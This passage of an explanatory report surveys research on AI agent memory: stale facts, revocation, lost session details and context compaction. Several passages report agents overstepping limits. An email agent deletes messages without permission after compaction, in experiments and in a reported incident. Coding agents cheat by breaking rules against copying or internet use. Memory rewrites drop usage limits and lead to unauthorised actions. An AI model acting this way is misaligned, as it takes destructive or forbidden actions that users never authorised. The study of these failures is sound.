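Retiring the old version of a fact when the new one arrives avoids contamination altogether, but the program must first detect that the two statements are versions of the same fact, which is called *same-fact detection*. This is easy when both statements name "Peter Sagan", but harder in Priya's case if Monday's note says "Halden: approval pending" and Thursday's says "The printing firm is cleared." A program that misses the link keeps both notes as separate facts, while one that links too readily might let Halden's approval overwrite another printer's pending status.

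Murshed tested several detectors, first with full names throughout and then with short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard" in later statements. When a detector found a match, the new statement overwrote the old one. The table shows how often the current version then came first in an ordinary similarity search.

| How the program detects the same fact | Full names (%) | Short names (%) |
|---|---|---|
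| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Closest spelling in that list | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| List plus a table of short forms | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Language model (GLM-4.6) | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Perfect detection | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Exact matching looks almost perfect when names stay the same, but when they changed, it left 89% of facts split across multiple entries. A benchmark that repeats the full name in every sentence would miss this problem.

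The embedding threshold, which many memory products use, both confused different facts and failed to link versions of the same fact, even with full names. In one run, 73 of the 995 statements overwrote a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store. GLM-4.6 rarely confused different facts, but it often failed to link versions of the same one. With short names, the search included the right entry among the model's four candidates 86% of the time, so the search was usually not the cause of these failures. The model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had no list of names to consult.

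Even perfect detection reached only 82.7% with short names, because the question still used the full name and the similarity search sometimes failed to match it with a statement about "Ebrard". When Murshed applied the name lookup to the question as well, the closest-spelling method rose from 71.4% to 83.1%, and the method with the table of short forms rose from 77.6% to 91.2%. Developers whose systems already identify names when storing statements could get this improvement with little extra work.

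These figures are probably optimistic. The lists contained exactly the people and organisations in the questions, and the questions always gave the full name. The closest-spelling method fell 11 points short of perfect detection with a list of 468 names, and 29 points short when the list was expanded to 2,995. Most of the short names were also simply parts of the full names. Matching by spelling can't connect the nickname "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. Murshed also did not test pronouns.

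### Overwriting or marking as invalid

A program that finds an outdated fact can delete it or keep it and mark it as outdated. Murshed compared the two methods and found that, when detection was good, both put the current version first for 97.2% of questions. Marking needed about twice the storage, 995 entries instead of 467.

With the weaker embedding threshold, marking did slightly worse than overwriting (82.1% versus 85.9%). But marking keeps the old statement, so people can restore it if it was marked by mistake. That is usually worth the extra space, especially for approvals, medical details or anything else whose history people may need to check.

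Neither method helps if an outdated statement arrives after the current one. When Murshed swapped the arrival order of the last two versions of a quarter of the facts, overwriting with exact name matching fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. For those facts, the store held only the outdated statement, without a contradiction that might have alerted the model. Comparing dates before overwriting restored the score to 97.2%, provided the dates were right. A program therefore needs either reliable dates or statements that reliably arrive in order.

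Timing can also cause errors on a smaller scale, when a search runs while an update is in progress. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026) reports that unprotected searches returned contradictory versions in 1.7% to 2.4% of cases, depending on how the updates were spaced. Two methods of coordinating searches with updates removed these conflicts.

A new fact that contradicts an old one doesn't always replace it. If a person holds two jobs, a rule of one entry per fact deletes something true. Two agents may also give conflicting reports with no sign of which is right. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which two reports placed the same object in different locations and a later check established where it was. A store that kept only the latest report gave one confident answer, which was right only by luck. A store that marked the location as disputed until the check arrived answered 97.9% of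 questions correctly afterwards. Graphiti, an open-source memory system that stores facts as links in a graph, usually settled on one location immediately and scored 39.3%.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes fixed rules for resolving conflicts in memory shared by several agents, with the option of leaving a conflict undecided. The rules produced 68% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45% fewer on another than always keeping the latest entry, but they also decided fewer cases. This is a good tradeoff if someone eventually reviews the undecided cases.

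### What Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem did

Murshed also ran existing memory systems on 150 of the changing facts. ERASE is a research method in which a model edits the stored facts nearest to each new statement. It had no suitable release, so Murshed rebuilt it from the published description. Qwen2.5-14B answered all the questions, without dates. The second column counts a result as current only if its text gives the current value and no outdated one.

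| System | Current version first (%) | Both versions in top five (%) | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers, short names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.0 | 97.3 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Mem0, release 2.0.11 | 48.0 | 94.7 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Mem0, release 0.1.118 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7 | 94.7 | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3 | 12.0 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
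| LangMem with Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3 | 17.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 41.3 |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0 | 10.0 | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3 | 6.0 | 98.0 | 81.3 |

Mem0's older release uses a model to decide whether each new statement should update or delete an existing memory. When the newer release processes new text, it only adds memories, and it ended up with 857 entries for 329 statements, compared with 238 for the older release. The older release still did only moderately better, and it did worse with short names. Qwen2.5 often marked a memory as updated without changing its outdated text.

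Graphiti correctly marked as invalid 157 of the 179 facts that a newer statement had replaced, but its default search still returned invalid facts alongside valid ones. Putting the valid facts first raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points, with no change to what Graphiti stored. The library has a filter for invalid facts, but the default settings don't use it.

LangMem's behaviour depended on the model that maintained its memory. Qwen2.5 mostly replaced old values. GLM-4.6 merged them into career histories, so the top result often listed every team a racer had ever joined. In a quarter of the top results, GLM-4.6 had also added events from after 2020, which must have come from its training because the benchmark's data ended that year. Some results counted as errors were true in the real world but did not match the benchmark's answer, so 61.3% may understate how useful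 these memories would be to a person.

ERASE with GLM-4.6 came closest to eliminating outdated answers. However, a model that can delete stale facts can also delete good ones. With Qwen2.5, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention. For 13% of facts, no version remained in the search results.

These results cover only 150 facts and one answering model, and they may change with the next release of each library. They still show why developers should test the installed version with its default settings rather than rely on a description of the design.

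### Waiting for enough evidence before revoking a memory

So far, each new statement has given the current value directly. Often, though, an agent only notices that something it used to do no longer works. One failure might be bad luck, so discarding the memory immediately could be a mistake, but keeping it too long is also harmful.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, designed a memory for this situation. Each record has a key, which identifies what the record is about, and a value, which is the current claim. The record might have the key "tool for reading CSV files" and the name of a tool as its value. It also counts how often later evidence has supported the value (*s*) and contradicted it (*f*). The program estimates how likely the value is to be valid as

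$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

It revokes the record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a record with eight confirmations and no contradictions starts at 0.9 and would need 21 contradictions to fall below 0.3. A second rule therefore revokes the record when fewer than 34% of recent outcomes were successes, as long as there have been at least three outcomes. Revoked records go into an archive the agent can't see, but the program can restore them if later evidence supports them.

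Zhou and colleagues tested the design on tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool. The right choice stayed mostly stable at first, then reversed completely without warning. During the full reversal, TEPA had a success rate of 0.950, compared with 0.309 for an agent with no memory and 0.210 for memory that kept every record active. TEPA without revocation scored 0.211, so revocation made the difference. A second test, with real files and software tools, gave almost the same figures.

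Keeping only the latest value also scored 0.210, because in this test that method recorded a new value only after a success. The agent kept following the old record and failing, so it rarely had the success it needed to replace that record.

### When memory is worse than no memory

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which outdated records make an agent worse than one with no memory. Let *E₀* be the error rate without memory. Seeing only memories that are still current would lower it by *b*, to *E₀* − *b*.

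Now add the outdated records. Let *ξ* be the chance that the agent sees one and *η* the chance that it follows one it sees. Following an outdated record produces a wrong answer, which adds *ξη* to the error rate if the agent would otherwise have been right:

$$E_{\text{memory}}=E_0-b+\xi\eta$$

Memory is therefore worse than no memory when

$$\xi\eta>b$$

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks without memory and would succeed at 80% with only current memories, so *b* is 0.20. If an outdated record turns up in half the tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time, *ξη* is 0.30. The success rate falls to 50%, which is worse than without memory. If showing dates reduces the chance of following the record to 20%, *ξη* falls to 0.10 and the success rate rises to 70%, which is 10 points higher than without memory.

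The condition also explains why similar levels of contamination can have such different results. Outdated memory is most dangerous where the agent would have done well without it. In *StaleBench*, Qwen2.5-14B gave the current value only 8.8% of the time without memory, so even badly contaminated memory was a great improvement. Zhou and colleagues ran another test in which a user's recent feedback contradicted an old profile. Without memory, the agent succeeded 83.7% of the time during the reversal, so *b* could be at most 0.163. Memory that kept everything reduced success to 13.8%.

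The TEPA results are less general than the 0.950 suggests. The researchers supplied the keys, so the program did not have to identify which records were about the same thing. When they corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's score during the reversal fell to 0.777. The tool and preference tasks also ran on fixed scripts instead of a language model, so they don't measure how often a real model would follow an outdated record.

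TEPA had mixed results when tested with a language model. On a short history of numbered facts, it scored 0.890, the same as keeping the latest value. On questions that required several linked facts, it scored 0.040, while keeping everything scored 0.080. On a very long history, TEPA scored 0 and keeping everything scored 0.350. Even on the user preferences, the best version of TEPA was no better overall than having no memory, which suggests that revocation can prevent a memory from doing harm without making it useful.

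### Changes that nobody states

All these methods depend on a visible conflict between the old information and the new, but people often reveal a change only indirectly. A user who has said that she cycles to work every day might later mention that she broke her leg playing basketball. She has not mentioned her commute, but an assistant should not suggest cycling this week.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind, each hidden in a long conversation history. In some, the new remark concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland flat. In others, such as the broken leg, one change has consequences for something else. For each scenario, the researchers asked three kinds of question:

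- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still commute by bicycle?").
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted ("Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?").
- An ordinary request mentions neither fact ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the whole history in its context, scored 55.2%, the highest of the existing models and systems. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The researchers also built CUPMEM, a memory prototype that used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The table compares CUPMEM with Gemini by percentage of acceptable responses.

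| Question | Gemini, same attribute | Gemini, knock-on change | CUPMEM, same attribute | CUPMEM, knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Loaded | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Ordinary request | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini could usually recognise that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but it often accepted the same fact when a loaded question assumed it. LightMem scored highest among the existing memory systems, with 17.8% overall. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the loaded questions, but 99% of the answers to those questions were still wrong, so recall was not the main problem. Earlier, when the new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old memory as well, but flagged only 3.3% of these old memories for an update.

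CUPMEM decides which memories are still current when it stores new information. A model looks for older memories that the change might affect, including memories about other parts of the user's life. It then keeps each one, marks it as outdated, replaces it, or records that the current value is unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But most of the improvement came from direct and loaded questions. On ordinary requests, which are closest to normal use, CUPMEM did worse than Gemini without any memory system.

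Some of the benchmark's expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who lived in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user might be on holiday. Similarly, a user with a broken leg who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan presumably already knows about the injury. The assistant would often do better to ask a brief question than to silently retire the memory.

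Memory systems also handle implied changes worse in other tests. In *MemDerive* (2026), they updated 82% of answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41% when the change had to be inferred. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that one model failed on two-thirds of items even when it read the old text and the correction together. The model used a correction only when the wording made clear how the correction related to the question. A developer could therefore record the consequence along with the change, for example, "Broken leg; do not suggest cycling until it heals."

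That note also shows why deleting the old memory would be wrong. The user has only paused cycling and may resume in a few months. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking which memories depend on one another, so that new evidence can change the status of every memory it affects while the old entries are kept as history. Its test cases use a fixed chain of two dependencies and one new piece of evidence. The facts about a real user have far more connections, and a person or a program has to identify them before the system can follow them.

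## What is lost between one session and the next?

At the end of a session, a memory system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the next session will need. Anthropic describes the task of Claude's memory in similar terms. Suppose Priya mentions on Thursday that Halden closes on Fridays. The remark seems trivial then, but it matters on Tuesday, when she wants the brochures by the end of the week.

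Compaction causes the same problem within a session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that once a summary replaces the history, anything the summary omits is unavailable to the model for the rest of that session. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), no one can detect the omission from the summary alone. For example, someone who reads only "Finance approved Halden" can't tell whether the approval had a condition.

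### Longer sessions leave fewer memories

*Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether session length affects what a system remembers. The researchers joined neighbouring sessions in 60 LongMemEval histories in twos, fours and eights, without changing the conversations or the questions. Mem0 and MemU, another open-source memory system, then wrote memories from each version, one session at a time.

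Both systems wrote less as the sessions grew longer. Accuracy also fell, though unevenly. The table shows what they stored from one history, but the session lengths are averages over all 60.

| Sessions joined | Tokens per session | Mem0 entries | Mem0 words | MemU entries | MemU words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,311 | 162 | 13,536 | 478 | 168,279 |
| In twos | 4,677 | 97 | 7,975 | 406 | 121,111 |
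| In fours | 9,577 | 59 | 5,584 | 324 | 86,753 |
| In eights | 20,085 | 28 | 2,202 | 18 | 29,203 |

The question for this history was how many days the user had spent camping. The correct answer was eight, with three days at Big Sur and five at Yellowstone. Mem0 and MemU both recorded the two trips from the original sessions. When the sessions were eight times as long, Mem0 recorded only Big Sur and MemU recorded only Yellowstone. The researchers checked the memory stores by hand and found many similar omissions. No search could have retrieved the missing information, because it wasn't in the stores.

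Mem0 seems to store a similar number of facts per session regardless of the session's length. If this history had the average number of sessions, Mem0 went from about three entries per session to about five, while the sessions became nearly nine times as long. Developers could probably recover some of the detail by splitting long sessions into shorter pieces before extraction. They should also be wary of benchmarks with short sessions, since a system that does well on 2,000 tokens of chat may lose much more from an afternoon's work.

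Which facts survived was also hard to predict. In another history, the user had bought a barbecue smoker. Mem0 recorded the purchase from the original sessions, missed it when the sessions were joined in pairs, recorded it in groups of four and missed it in groups of eight. MemU missed it in the original sessions and in pairs, but recorded it in groups of four. Cai and colleagues conclude that a fact's survival depends on the surrounding text as well as its importance. Some of this variation may be random, and repeated runs would show how much.

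Their own system, Threader, stores the turns word for word and uses a small model to decide whether each new turn continues the current topic or starts another. On LongMemEval's 500 questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90.6% correctly with Threader, 84.8% with EverMemOS (the best of seven rival systems), and 57.2% with Mem0. Dividing the text by topic explains only part of Threader's lead, since accuracy was still 86.4% when the researchers used fixed-length chunks of the same raw text.

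Raw text leaves more work for the model that answers. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, Threader scored 63% on questions about a user's preferences, compared with 90% for EverMemOS, which builds user profiles in advance. With GPT-5-mini, both scored 97%.

### Facts separated from their circumstances

A system can keep a fact but lose the information needed to judge whether it applies. Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026) call this *context collapse* in *RaMem*. For example, a user may have discussed three versions of a travel plan with the same friend. If the store contains only three short statements about the plan, all of them look relevant to a question about it, and nothing shows which version the user means. The researchers found that SimpleMem often ranked a memory from the wrong session first on questions with easily confused contexts.

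When RaMem writes a memory, it also records the time of the event, the time of the conversation, the participants, the location and the topic. When a question arrives, a model separates what the user wants to know from the conditions that a valid memory should meet. In "What did Sarah decide after the appointment in late March?", the user wants Sarah's decision, and the conditions are the appointment and the date.

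The program then looks for sessions that overlap with the period in the question. A session from *s₁* to *s₂* overlaps with a period from *t₁* to *t₂* when

$$s_1\le t_2\quad\text{and}\quad s_2\ge t_1$$

For a question about 20 to 31 March, a session on 29 March qualifies and one on 4 April does not. But Sarah might have mentioned her March decision in April, so the program can widen the period slightly. It also ranks other relevant memories lower instead of discarding them. If it can't reliably work out the conditions, it uses an ordinary search. The model that writes the answer receives each memory with its recorded circumstances.

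Yang and colleagues used LoCoMo to compare RaMem with seven other memory systems and with giving the model the whole history. SimpleMem was the strongest of these alternatives overall. The table gives the mean F1 score across LoCoMo's four question types. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the expected one.

| Model | SimpleMem | RaMem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.1 | 46.5 | 7.4 |
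| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 47.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4 | 37.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.0 | 21.7 | 3.7 |

The published averages show larger differences, from 6.7 to 12.6 points, but they aren't comparable. RaMem's average appears to give more weight to question types with more examples, while the other systems' averages are plain means. RaMem does improve on the other systems, but by less than the paper suggests. With GPT-4o, it also did worse on questions about a single fact than giving the model the whole history, scoring 52.9 compared with 61.6.

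RaMem's extra fields would help an agent tell Monday's note about Halden from Thursday's. But no field stores a condition such as "only after the contract is signed", so the condition is kept only if the model includes it in the text of the memory.

Systems often lose this kind of restriction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models rewrote stored memories, keeping a claim but dropping its source's limits on using it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. For Halden, a label could mark the approval as conditional, making a later summary less likely to turn it into permission to order.

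### Rules that disappear while the work continues

Compaction is most dangerous when it removes an instruction about what the agent must not do. The agent still has its goal and can carry on, so nothing appears wrong.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could list, read and delete email. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete but added "don't act until I tell you to." When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b, summarised it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

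In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the rule requiring permission in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule.

Repeating the rule in the user's first message after compaction only reduced the number from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so restoring the rule would not have corrected everything.

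Wang and colleagues tested 15 rules in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods kept only 17% of the rules on average. Keeping just the last five turns preserved almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Rules survived more often in shorter histories and when the user stated them shortly before compaction. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of rules one method kept from 24% to 38%.

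The 17% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. The researchers built each chat history by joining separate conversations, 128 on average, with the rule in the first message. A model could reasonably assume that the rule applied only to a conversation that had ended. But rules also disappeared from real coding sessions that the researchers had not joined together, where no method kept more than 29% of the 126 rules that people had written in their requests.

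Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found better results in 44 other coding sessions, in which people used Claude Code. The summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions, counting descriptions of what the user wanted the agent to build. They lost only 6% of those descriptions, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also found that rules about how to work survived least often.

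Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can finish a program without remembering that the user told it not to touch the database.

This loss can go unnoticed in ordinary test scores. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing software under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The agents were given the rules only once, at the start. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, because each new summary drew on the last one. The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

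Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Yet when the researchers triggered compaction earlier and more often, the test scores in this experiment barely changed for any of the three models.

The rules missing from the summaries do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction. The cheating may instead have caused the omissions, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in the summary.

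Keeping a separate list of rules works much better than improving the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the program added to the summary after compaction. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, while the summaries alone contained 1% to 12%. The researchers then gave a model two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time from the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

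Such a list also needs a way to retire rules. If a user says "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later confirms, the rule is out of date.

Another option is to shorten the history without rewriting the user's messages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of coding agents in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. The paper infers that rules are lost through rewriting rather than shortening. The study can't show this because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods left the original task prompt in the context, so neither could lose the rules in it. Still, users' messages are usually much shorter than tool results, so keeping them intact as a precaution takes up little of the context.

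### A deleted inbox and a forgetful coding agent

Wang and colleagues based their email test on an incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her email without asking. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop the agent.

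Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her "real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction", after which the agent lost her instruction to wait. This would explain why the problem did not appear in the smaller test inbox.

This explanation comes from Yue herself, however, and she had some doubts because she had earlier tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one. The later experiment shows that her explanation is plausible but does not confirm it. Reports also differ about the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

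A fault in Claude Code in spring 2026 is better documented, because Anthropic, which makes the product, traced the cause. Claude generates written reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 26 March the company changed what happened when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program would clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper.

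A bug cleared all but the most recent block of Claude's reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see its edits and tool calls but not why it had made them. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The fault got past code reviews by people and programs and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Two other changes also lowered quality for some users that spring, so it is impossible to tell how many complaints came from the missing reasoning.

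Here the program discarded text that its designers expected the agent to need less, so the loss didn't come from a model writing a bad summary. Salle and colleagues tested a milder version by removing old reasoning just before each summary. GPT-5.4's score on a benchmark for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6 was unaffected. Since Opus 4.6 was also one of the two models in the Claude Code incident, this suggests that losing the reasoning on every turn is much worse than losing it occasionally.

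### Progress files, task lists and version history

An agent that may lose its context can write down the state of its work first. For long projects, as VentureBeat reports, Anthropic gives the first session the job of preparing files for the later ones. According to a summary by ZenML, these include:

- a script that starts the software the agent is building
- a log of completed work
- a list of features, which turns the user's short request into hundreds of requirements that the agent can test
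- a first saved version of the code in git, a program that records every change to a set of files

These files preserve different information between sessions. The feature list keeps details of the request that a summary might omit. Git shows exactly what changed and lets a later session undo it. The log can record what the code does not show, such as an approach the agent tried and abandoned.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) applies similar methods to research projects that run for several days. For such projects, Anthropic recommends telling the agent to read the "Current status" and "Next steps" in its progress file before it writes any code. Otherwise, the agent may repeat work or try something that has already failed.

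A program can deliberately end a session and start a new one if its files contain enough information for the new agent to continue. Anthropic's article on building long-running applications describes doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not prevent this, but starting a new session did. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so Anthropic stopped using the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites them as a fix that became outdated as models improved.

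There is little direct evidence of how much progress files help. Anthropic compared a single agent with a team that planned its work, tested the results and communicated through files. Both were asked to build a program for making video games. The team's game worked, while the single agent's did not respond to input. But the team's run cost more than 20 times as much, and the team had a planner and a tester as well as the files, so this one comparison cannot isolate the effect of the files.

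Salle and colleagues argue that benchmark scores survive compaction largely because agents can reread their own work on disk. But when the program wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the research benchmark stayed about the same, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. This is indirect evidence that a short note on what to do next is probably more useful than a huge transcript that the agent has to search.

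Rules like "ask before deleting" belong in a file that the program loads automatically, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, because an agent that has lost a rule has no obvious reason to look for it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets an agent save what it learns and fetch it when needed, which keeps the context short. This works for reference material like past test results, because the agent can notice that it needs them.

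### Rewriting memory between sessions

Notes also become repetitive and contradictory as sessions accumulate, so some systems have a model reorganise the memory store in the background. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming" and describes it as a way for Claude to organise its memory and correct mistakes.

Doing this between sessions avoids making the user wait and lets the model compare notes from several sessions at once. It might find that three separate notes describe the same preference, or that a later correction contradicts an old entry. It can also identify which subjects have come up again since it first wrote the notes.

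But the user's next request is still unknown, and each rewrite can lose more information, as happened with AgingBench's consolidating agent. A background pass can also add errors. GLM-4.6, for example, put events from its training into LangMem's store.

These errors can become permanent. Suppose the intake agent saved "Finance approved Halden" on Thursday and recorded the condition in a second note. Overnight, a background pass merges both notes into a list of approved vendors, omits the condition and deletes the originals. The purchasing agent now sees Halden listed as approved, with nothing to contradict it. If the next pass reads only that list, it cannot detect the mistake.

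A safer system keeps the original conversations and rereads them each time it rewrites its notes. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, going back to the original conversations was the only method that repaired the notes. Keeping earlier versions of the notes would also let a person who noticed a bad merge undo it.

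## Would longer context windows or stronger models solve the problem?

Most of the faults described so far arise because a program has to choose what the model sees. If the whole history fits into the context, no model has to guess what will matter later, no search can miss a passage, and no summary can drop a condition. AgingBench offers some support for this, since gpt-6-luna got almost all the planted facts right from the whole history, while the older gpt-4o-mini got very few. On this view, memory systems are a workaround for small windows and weak models, and developers will soon not need them.

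### How well models now read a million tokens

Current context windows are very large. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of a million tokens for Anthropic's strongest public model. An average LongMemEval session is 2,311 tokens long, so about 400 would fit in GPT-6.2 Astra's window. Agents that use tools fill the space much faster. The sessions in the email-deletion test passed 100,000 tokens, and nine of that size would nearly fill the same window.

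Models have also become much better at finding things in long contexts. The usual test, MRCR v2, is a long conversation in which the user makes eight almost identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject. The model then has to reproduce its answer to one of them, say the third. The table combines scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the vendor blog CodingFleet and AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which repeats Anthropic's figures. Some scores are for a million tokens and others for 512,000 to a million, so small differences mean little.

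| Model | MRCR v2 score near a million tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at context lengths between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Progress has been uneven, since Opus 4.7 did far worse than its predecessor, but the tendency of models to miss passages is no longer a good general argument against long contexts.

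MRCR only asks a model to find a passage and copy it. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 81% on a separate test of reasoning over long texts. The two tests are too different for the gap between scores to be a precise measure, but working with scattered information does seem to be harder than finding it. In a clear example from AgingBench, gpt-6-luna usually miscounted how many values an attribute had taken when there were thirty changes, even though every change was in its context.

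OpenAI does not rely on the context window alone either. In Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when the window fills up and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced these features because each compaction could lose details such as why a fix had failed.

### Does length itself do harm?

Evidence from 2025 suggests that longer inputs make models perform worse even when they can retrieve all the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. With perfect retrieval, their performance still fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the input stayed well within the lengths the models were supposed to handle. Putting the evidence immediately before the question did not prevent a similar drop.

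The researchers' remedy was to have the model recite the evidence before trying to solve the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) similarly found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

These models are now several generations old, and the MRCR scores show that such results date quickly. It would be wrong to assume that a current model loses anywhere near 85%. Some of the effect probably remains, though. In AgingBench, mixing the evidence with other material made gpt-6-luna less reliable with several memory systems. A larger context can also hold more outdated statements, and these lowered accuracy in the numbered-statement test.

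### The same task in one message or several

A model can have every necessary fact in its context and still give a wrong answer because of the order in which the facts arrived. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts over the following turns.

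The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Whole:** the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- **List:** the model receives all the pieces in one message, as bullet points.
- **Split:** the model receives at most one piece per turn.

The list condition checks whether cutting up the instruction lost any information. Fifteen models attempted every task ten times in each condition, apart from two that skipped the summary task. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the test:

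| Task | Whole | List | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Call the right tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Solve a maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all the models and tasks, list scores were 95% of the whole-instruction scores, while split scores were only 61%, which is the 39% drop people usually quote from the paper. The paper's introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of about 28%, but the full results support the 39% figure.

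Apart from the summary task, these conversations were short, so a longer window would not have helped. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

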